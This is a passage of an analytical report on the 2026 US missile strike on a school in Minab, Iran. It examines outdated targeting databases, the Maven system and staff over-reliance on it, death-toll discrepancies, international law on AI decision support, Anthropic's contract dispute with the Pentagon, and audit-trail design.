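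Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News that the school served the children of the Guard's navy personnel and that its location showed the use of human shields (Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Even if she is right about the pupils' parents, the building was still a school. The presence of a school beside a base is also a reason for planners to take more care over which building they target.

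### The analyst's note

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst examining possible future targets noticed changes at the site and entered remarks about them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the military's official database for developing targets, and the remarks never reached commanders. This account comes from people familiar with the inquiry, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed that the building looked like a school and told one other person. Both reports may concern the same analyst.

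Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the targeting database. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in July that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target (Kaine 2026). No public source describes what these reviews checked. Reviewers could have confirmed that a building still stood at the listed coordinates without checking what people were using it for.

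Outdated imagery, the cause given in many summaries, does not fully explain the strike. According to the New York Times, targeting officials used imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. If so, the newest picture dated from about 2019, roughly two years after the walls were complete and a year after the play markings were visible from space. Unless the pictures in the target folder were older or much coarser than these reports suggest, they already showed a school. In that case, the staff either failed to recognise it or relied on the written classification without studying the pictures.

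Some people in the system reportedly knew the data was stale. Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that this contributed to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A commander who never received the analyst's note could not have known about this particular school, but a general warning that target data was years old would have been a reason to recheck every site that might have changed.

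### The database and its late replacement

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. The DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, is responsible for it. Bloomberg reviewed the April 2026 revision of a non-public Pentagon targeting doctrine, which still describes MIDB as the authoritative source of target intelligence worldwide.

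MIDB also serves as the national database for no-strike lists. This may have weakened a safeguard, because staff who check a proposed target against the no-strike list are consulting the same database that supplied the target. If nobody has updated the database to show that a naval building has become a school, the check will probably find no conflict.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon plans to replace it with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS, which will automate more of the work. Both systems are now in use, but the transition is years behind schedule. At least two tools that analysts use to comment on imagery have historically not been connected to the targeting database, and people familiar with the tools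 told Bloomberg that this is still the case. MARS would therefore have prevented the Minab error only if someone had also connected it to the analyst's tool or entered the remark by hand.

The military had dealt with outdated target data before. In the mid-2010s, some of its data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. In 2017, as relations with North Korea deteriorated, the intelligence agencies began to update several thousand outdated targets with new satellite images and other intelligence, and the critical information alone took more than a year. These cases suggest that planners could have thoroughly updated the Iranian target list, but only if they had started long before the final days of February.

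### How the school became a first-day target

Central Command gave high priority to the Guard's navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, along with other potential targets. The inquiry officials said that the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day, and that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

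It is unclear how much Maven's ranking mattered. Even without any software, a commander who wanted to cripple the Guard's navy might have chosen a building labelled as part of a naval compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that the language model Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No published account connects Claude to the Minab site.

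The inquiry officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for finalising targets. According to The New Indian Express, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the collapse of diplomatic talks forced staff to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. By contrast, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the attack in the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* as the result of months, and in some cases years, of planning and refinement against these targets.

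Both descriptions can be accurate if the military compiled the list over years and chose the first day's targets in a hurry. In that case, haste explains only the last missed opportunity to catch the mistake, because staff had reviewed the building several times since 2019, at times when no attack was imminent.

Nobody has published the number of people who checked the list, so the time spent on each target is unknown. If, for example, 50 reviewers had each worked ten hours a day for three days, they would have had 90 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. That is enough time to search the internet or look at a commercial map, but far too little to repeat the kind of refresh that the agencies carried out for North Korea.

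### Several checks of one classification

The site passed through the usual series of reviews. Confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. This does not show that several people had confirmed the classification independently. Officers at Central Command reportedly created the strike coordinates from the DIA's data without checking whether it was current, and Just Security argues that a legal review based on the same data would not have exposed the mistake.

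The wrong classification probably also affected the forecast of civilian deaths. As Just Security points out, an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility could have expected little harm to civilians. A low forecast would have given a commander no reason to look more closely.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a final review normally done 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers notice an anomaly, they send the target for analysis by computer vision, which can compare satellite images from different dates. The software therefore examines only targets that a person already doubts. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone requested this analysis for Minab.

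Target vetting has the same weakness. The 2018 doctrine made it optional so that the intelligence agencies could concentrate on risky cases, and the doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed also calls it an "optional process". Nobody had marked Minab as a risky case in the targeting database, so the rule gave commanders no particular reason to request vetting.

Vetting might have caught the error because, according to former intelligence officials, it includes reviewing new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. The 2019 note recorded such a disagreement, but vetters would have needed access to the tool that contained it. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" for a commander to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but according to The Decoder, it is unclear whether the command started the optional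 vetting process. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career field and that he could hardly find staff for it as early as 2017.

The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation staff did not see the target. The Pentagon had built up this staff after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that it hired about 166 people. Hegseth then cut the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to people with direct knowledge of the cuts. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. Hvylya, relaying The Economist, reports a smaller cut there, to a third of earlier staffing, but the sources may have counted at different times or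 included different posts.

No member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The inquiry officials attribute this both to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning, so restoring the nine posts alone would not have been enough. The team's review had become routine but was not mandatory. Checking 1,000 targets in days would have meant 100 each for a team of ten, or all 1,000 for one person.

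It is unclear from Bloomberg's reporting whether such a review would have raised doubts about Minab. The team's work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and assessing whether civilians were present. A map made from public sources could have shown the school, but one made from the military's database probably would not have.

### The missiles and the number of dead

Caine said that the main attack began at 1:15 a.m. in Washington (9:45 a.m. in Iran) and that the Navy's Tomahawks were the first weapons fired from the sea, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Missiles hit the school between about 10:00 and 10:45, during morning lessons. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

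On 11 March, the Washington Post reported that the school building had been on a US target list (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list, may have been mistaken* (2026)). If the Post's sources are right, the missiles hit the building planners had aimed them at, rather than straying from the base next door. The same day, The New York Times (2026) reported that the military had found the United States responsible in its preliminary findings. The government has not publicly accepted this finding. Cooper later testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, and President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

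Accounts of the strike also differ on the number of missiles and the time between them. The inquiry officials count two Tomahawks, which hit the building and its grounds. An earlier Just Security article counts three missiles and reports that after the first hit, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile then hit. A Fox News photo caption puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions expert who examined images for Reuters thought the school and the compound had been hit at almost the same time. The interval matters because a long gap would have given the attackers a chance to see the result of the first strike and cancel any further ones.

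Published death tolls range from about 150 to nearly 200. The most detailed is the count that Minab's general prosecutor called final in early April, reported in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). It consists of 120 students, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic, which adds up to 156.

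| When published | Who gave the figure | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of March | Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students | Stewart and Ali |
| 11 March | Iranian state media | At least 175 people | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Early April | Minab's general prosecutor | 156, including 120 students | DeCamp |
| June | Bloomberg | Nearly 200, including about 120 children | Los Angeles Times |
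| July | Two legal scholars | At least 157, including 120 schoolchildren | Woodcock and Dorsey |
| Later in 2026 | Bloomberg | More than 150, including at least 123 children | Los Angeles Times |

The figures of 165 to 180 mostly date from March, before the prosecutor's count, but newspapers and scholars kept repeating them. Definitions may explain some of the remaining differences. The prosecutor counted 120 students, while Bloomberg counted 123 children, some of whom may not have attended the school. Zand told Fox News that nobody independent of the Iranian authorities had confirmed the toll, and asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The prosecutor's list includes 73 boys and 47 girls, which suggests that the school taught both and that many news reports were wrong to call it a girls' school. A UN fact-finding mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that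 the strike was a war crime, also puts the toll at more than 150.

### Did people or Maven cause the error?

Albergotti's sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. In March they blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can examine far more information than a human staff, and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The inquiry officials later told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. For reasons the officials could not explain, these staff expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on potential targets.

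In both accounts, the error came from people, who classified the building and failed to correct the classification after it became a school. An outdated record can lead to a wrong strike without any AI. In 1999, the United States mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

Albergotti and the inquiry officials disagree about whether AI contributed to the strike. Albergotti concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong, but the inquiry officials list over-reliance on AI among several causes. The officials were better placed to know, because Albergotti's sources spoke before the investigators submitted their report in April and mostly described how the military normally selects targets, saying what "would have" happened at Minab. But the officials have not said how many people relied too heavily on Maven, or given an example of someone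 who skipped a check because of it. Their account supports the claim that staff misunderstood the software, but it does not establish that the strike would have been cancelled if staff had understood it.

Together, the two accounts suggest how the last review could have missed the mistake. Reviewers were supposed to request a computer comparison of the images if they noticed something odd. If some of them expected Maven to flag anything odd, each safeguard depended on the other to detect the first sign of a problem.

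Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data fed into the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame for the strike. This does not contradict the inquiry officials, who have not claimed that Maven malfunctioned. Software can work as designed and still contribute to a mistake if its users believe it performs a check that it does not. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often develop an understanding that differs from the contract.

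It is unclear who should have corrected the users' expectation that Maven would check the intelligence. Several former senior military officials work for Palantir, including some who keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. It is not public whether any of them, or any commander, knew that staff expected this.

The speed of targeting with Maven may have mattered more than any particular output. Defense One (2026) interprets the strike as a sign that the system processes targets faster than people can validate them. This is plausible, since without Maven the staff might have prepared fewer targets for the first day and left Minab out. But extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to check sources outside the database, and reviewers in earlier years had more time yet left the record unchanged.

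Crootof argues that the Pentagon had a deeply flawed process for selecting targets and had scrapped the practices meant to prevent such mistakes, so the use of AI is not the main issue. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Her argument fits most of the later evidence, including the cuts and the unconnected databases. It is less persuasive if it treats the software as a side issue, since the process she wants the Pentagon to repair includes how far staff may rely on a tool, and for what.

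### What changed after the strike

*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a Yeshiva World article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software had already caught some anomalies. This gives some support to Albergotti's sources, who thought software could have detected the school, but it also suggests that in February Maven lacked the check that some staff were counting on.

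Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The added intelligence may be the most useful change for a case like Minab, because the school's website and the commercial images were not in the military's database. The revised doctrine of April has an updated section on reducing civilian injuries and on criteria for identifying a target, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called a "key update". In June the Pentagon introduced a project that uses AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, for similar automated checks, which could include comparing a target with public sources such as Google Maps.

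Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published a test of the new functions. Testers could give the revised Maven only the information available on 27 February and check whether it flags the school and a sample of other sites whose use has changed. They would also have to count the real military sites it flags by mistake.

Maven still cannot correct MIDB, the authoritative database. If Maven flags a school and an analyst removes it from one strike plan, somebody must also change the school's entry in MIDB. Otherwise the correction will stay in a separate system, as the analyst's remarks did in 2019, and the next planner may still find the building listed as a naval facility.

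## Which rules apply to a model that only advises?

The same legal standards, including the duties of distinction and precaution, apply to an attack whether staff plan it with the Maven Smart System or with paper maps. But few rules deal specifically with software that recommends a target and leaves the approval to a person. For more than a decade governments have mostly negotiated over autonomous weapons. The rules they have written or proposed depend on whether a person selects the target, as a person formally does with a decision-support system.

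### Who selects the target

Most of the special rules for autonomous weapons don't apply to a model that only advises, even though both may make the same mistake from the same evidence. If an armed drone circles over the two-storey building, matches the cars outside to a stored profile of a command post and fires a missile, it is an autonomous weapon. If a model makes the same match but only puts the building on a list, and an officer approves the strike after twenty seconds, the model is a decision-support system.

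Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the US Department of Defense's definition as the standard one. It covers any weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. They consider this too broad because it includes landmines, missile interceptors that have existed for decades and, read literally, combat dogs. Yet the definition does not cover Lavender, which nominated people as targets but did not release weapons.

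A government can also choose a definition that suits its own arsenal. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that it picked the strict definition so that it could say this.

US commanders draw the same line between advice and autonomy. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, separates AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The article also quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that the military used AI in Iran to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is an average of about one target every three minutes. By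 Deptula's test, AI was still only supporting the kill chain if a person decided on each strike, however little time that person had.

Villar would instead draw the line at software that generates target profiles. She accepts software that gathers and displays information, because the operator can still work out who is a lawful target. By her standard, Gospel would be unacceptable and a searchable map acceptable. Maven is harder to place because it both displays detections and ranks possible targets.

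Villar also argues that militaries turn to advisory systems to gain the public acceptance that autonomous weapons lack. Officials do stress human approval when they defend the software. But Maven saves enough labour that an army would want it anyway, so it is hard to show that public acceptance is the motive.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a chosen ship, attacks only targets an operator has selected. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before the military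 fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval.

The directive mentions some advisory functions, such as pointing out potential targets to an operator, but as parts of a weapon system. A headquarters platform that combines many data sources and serves many kinds of weapon fits that category poorly. Maven would not need the senior officials' approval even if a lawyer counted it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because an operator selects the targets.

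Lyngaas points out in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the directive does not specify what "appropriate" means. The requirement also concerns design, so a system satisfies it by allowing a commander to exercise judgement, even if the commander has no time to do so in a particular case. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The requirement does not mandate this, so the official was describing either the department's practice or its own reading of the policy.

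Separate Pentagon guidelines from 2020 use almost the same phrase about AI in general, so they also cover advisory models. But a commander cannot tell from the phrase how long a check should take, what error rate is acceptable or whether a reviewer needs a source that the model did not use.

Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that the 2023 directive was still in effect. Lundgren and Wood's draft, dated 3 November, cites the 2023 text for the US definition, which suggests the Pentagon had not replaced it by then.

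### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers the weapon and its expected uses, so it does not establish that any particular attack is lawful. Each state designs its own procedure, and the treaty does not require it to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy.

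Lawyers disagree about whether targeting software needs such a review, since the treaty defines none of the three terms. On a narrow reading, a weapon is something that injures or destroys, along with the equipment that makes it work. Software that ranks names doesn't injure or destroy anything, and is more like a map or an informant's report. If everything that informs an attack needed a weapons review, the requirement would also cover radios and spreadsheets.

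On a broad reading, "means" and "method" must cover something that "weapon" does not. On that reading, a force that attacks thousands of people because a model rated them statistically similar to known fighters has adopted a new method of attack, even if it drops an old type of bomb. This argument is more persuasive for Lavender, as the officers described its use, than for a program that translates documents, because it depends on how far the output determines whom or what the force attacks. The same software could therefore need a review in one unit but not in another.

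Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) leans towards the broad reading. It refers to AI-enabled methods of warfare and presents the duty of review as one way to learn how a system behaves before anyone relies on it. But it warns against treating AI as a single "weapon", because the effects of AI depend on the data and other software used with it. At Minab, reviewers who examined only Maven's code might have found nothing wrong, since the error was in a database.

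Reviewers would also struggle to get reliable evidence. According to Human Rights Watch, engineers find it hard to formally prove that probabilistic systems are reliable. They rely on simulations and trials, which provide only partial evidence, and data from one war may be a poor test for the next.

Frequent changes of model add to the difficulty, because a review of Maven with Claude would not cover Maven with Grok. The Pentagon tests new models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Before approving each new Claude model for operations, the department and cloud companies give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. These tests measure performance and security, but a legal reviewer would still have to judge whether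 the model performs well enough for its role in choosing targets.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so one state can block a new protocol.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The group left open whether the instrument should be legally binding.

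A review conference in Geneva considered that question in November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

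Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate one.

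Counts of support for a treaty differ. The ICRC refers to 163 states that called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. The gap is to be expected, because voting for a resolution commits a government to less than agreeing to negotiate from a particular draft, and states outside the convention can vote in the General Assembly.

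The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots would also ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

None of these proposals would have covered the reported use of Lavender. The definition Villar quotes from the talks covers only weapons that work "without intervention by a human operator". The officers in Gaza approved names, and commanders ordered strikes. A 20-second approval still counts as intervention unless states agree on what adequate intervention involves.

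### Talks and declarations on military AI

A separate UN discussion does include advisory models. The UN convened informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 under a General Assembly resolution, open to states and other participants. The exchanges were meant to help decide which concerns to take up next, not to negotiate a treaty. In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch asked states to clarify how existing law applies and to identify where they need new rules.

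Governments have also adopted political declarations, which are not legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced further documents, including a "Blueprint for Action" in 2024. The US declaration and the REAIM documents address military AI generally, so they cover decision-support systems. A declaration from the AI Action Summit in Paris is narrower and deals with human control of AI-enabled weapons.

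Human Rights Watch credits these initiatives with raising awareness but criticises their abstract language of "responsibility", which it fears could obscure duties that states already have under international law.

Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a dedicated process, or take no specific approach. They find that the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of these options, and that the choice will depend on what governments are willing to pursue. Adding decision support to the existing talks would use diplomats' experience with human control, but it would bring a second contested subject into a forum that any one state can block. A dedicated process would avoid this problem but have to start from the beginning.

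### Is existing law enough?

Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons have generally argued that humanitarian law already governs every weapon, and that states should apply that law properly before adding new rules. The Pentagon has a similar position on advisory AI. Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions", and a department official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command are responsible.

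This approach has advantages for advisory software. The commander who approves a target already has to verify it and weigh the expected harm to civilians, and this duty still applies when the software changes. A treaty on decision support would have to distinguish a model that ranks targets from a search engine or a database, and developers could redesign their products to stay outside the definition.

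Lyngaas reports that the law places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a military may use AI. The law requires "feasible" checks but sets no minimum time or maximum error rate, so a force could claim to comply whether it spends thirty minutes or twenty seconds on each name. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. That test is workable after a strike, but a commander can apply it beforehand only with some knowledge of how often the model is wrong, and militaries have published very little about that.

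Human Rights Watch tries to derive a firmer limit from existing law. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. The organisation argues that a force cannot use lack of time as an excuse if it shortened the time by choosing a fast AI-enabled method. It cites Project ASGARD, a prototype that the British army presented in 2025 as able to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

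The argument applies well to planned attacks. At Minab, officials attributed the hurry partly to the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day, and the school building could not move. The argument applies less well to a mobile rocket launcher that may leave or fire within minutes, because the enemy then creates the time pressure.

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also want an immediate moratorium on AI as "the basis for targeting decisions", until states have adopted rules that keep the speed and scale of attacks within what users can mentally handle. The Israeli military already says that neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target, so it could claim that a moratorium worded this way required no change. A ban on strikes that lack a source independent of the model would be harder to avoid, and an investigator could check compliance.

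### What Anthropic refused

Suppliers can limit the use of their models by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

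The two sides argued about different things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Hegseth mainly argued that no supplier should have a veto over the military. There is a good case that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight a war. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

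Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, alleged that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations. He later explained that the company had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called in real time. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 p.m. that day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk. The main attack on Iran, in which officials reportedly used Claude, began about nine and a half hours after Trump's order.

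### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's actions in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
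| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's restrictions | Not sabotage or subversion | Training that limits Claude can count as manipulation |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | An injunction blocks the designation | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic |

The appeals court split two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function, not the supplier's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as not covering a supplier that is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

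The courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude in different ways, which may both be accurate. The California court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model after delivery. The appeals court relied on the fact that training before delivery affects what a model will refuse to do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, and that the appeals court also cited past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

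The appeals ruling may discourage suppliers from building limits into their models. If a company trained a model to refuse to nominate people as targets, the Pentagon could cite that training as a reason to exclude it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

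### What the contract left open

The lawsuits were about procurement, free speech and fair procedure, and the limit at issue would have allowed most of the uses of AI described in earlier sections. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare, but it did not refuse to let Claude summarise intelligence or propose and rank targets for a person to approve. If Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets in Iran, as reported, that use was compatible with the limit as long as people made the decisions.

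The two sides apparently agreed on this. An Anthropic executive had once questioned Claude's use in a military operation that the court's order does not name. Michael described that use as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, and Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to it.

A stricter contract could require a reviewer to consult an independent source before approving a target that Claude proposed. But Anthropic could not have enforced such a term, because it would have had no technical means of finding out if a unit had begun to approve Claude's suggestions without reading them. The Pentagon could also switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

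## What record would an audit need, and do militaries keep it?

Enforcing a contract term that requires reviewers to consult an independent source would require an audit trail showing what the reviewers did. There is little public evidence on whether armed forces keep such records, and most of it comes from the United States. In one case, US Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI to help plan a strike that killed a civilian.

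### The record of one strike

Suppose a force bombs the two-storey building on 11 March, and it turns out to have been a repair shop. The table shows an invented audit trail for the strike.

| Field | Entry | Errors it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Source data and dates | Drone video from 3–9 March; one intercepted call from 6 March; database entry "command post", last checked two years earlier | Outdated information, or two reports that come from one observation |
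| Model version and settings | Version 4, installed on 1 March; developers tested it only on rural sites | An untested update, or use in conditions unlike the tests |
| Score and threshold | Score 80; threshold 75, lowered from 85 on 8 March | A nomination that exists only because someone relaxed the standard |
| Alternatives shown | Screen displayed "command post" and left out the model's second choice, "vehicle workshop" | A display that concealed a plausible civilian explanation |
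| Reviewer's actions | Opened the summary for 20 seconds; did not open the video or the database history | A check that tested nothing |
| Dissent | Colleague's note of 9 March: "Customers by day? Could be a garage"; nobody copied it into the summary | A doubt that staff lost or ignored |
| Approvals | Lawyer on 10 March at 14:05 and commander at 14:30, both from the one-page summary | Several approvals that rest on the same evidence |
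| Outcome | Building destroyed at 2:10 a.m.; no check on the ground; on 20 March a relative reports two mechanics dead | A false positive, or a failure to look for one |

If the force had kept only the score and the approvals, an auditor would see only that the building scored above the threshold and that a lawyer and a commander had both accepted it. The other fields point to different causes that need different remedies. The force would need fresh intelligence to correct the old database entry, while the auditor would need to trace the lowered threshold to whoever ordered the change. The colleague's note would show that someone had the right answer in time, as the analyst's 2019 remarks did at Minab.

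These entries are of little use to an auditor unless they share a reference number. The video, the score, the legal advice and the damage assessment are usually stored in separate systems, and the auditor has to match them to reconstruct how the decision was made.

Recorded review times can also be misleading. A twenty-second review is inadequate for someone new to the building but may be enough for an analyst who studied it for an hour the day before. A window can stay open while the reviewer is away, and the software will not record a phone call to an informant unless the reviewer enters it. The force should therefore let reviewers add work they did outside the software, and auditors should interview them before drawing conclusions from the times alone.

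The force should keep the same record for nominations that reviewers rejected. Otherwise, an auditor cannot tell whether the analyst who approved the repair shop rejects one nomination in three or has never rejected one.

### What a log leaves unexplained

A stored threat score of 80 does not show why the model returned it. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* raises this problem for investigators. Engineers could save every intermediate calculation, but those millions of numbers would not explain the score in terms a commander could assess.

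Explanation methods are meant to give a reason for a model's score by estimating how much each input contributed, but the estimates can mislead. Suppose a model gives a building 80 points if there is heavy night traffic or if a call mentions the street, and 20 points if there is neither. If both are present, removing either one leaves the score at 80, so a method that removes inputs one at a time finds that neither matters, although removing both would lower the score by 60 points. Another common method averages over the different orders in which the inputs could be added, and it credits each with 30 points. A reader might conclude that the building would have scored 50 without the call, when it would still have scored 80. Both calculations are correct, but neither directly shows an auditor whether the building would have made the list without a particular piece of evidence. To find out,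 she has to rerun the model with that evidence removed.

A language model can give reasons for its ranking when asked. But it generates them the same way it generates any other text, so they may be plausible without describing the computation that produced the ranking.

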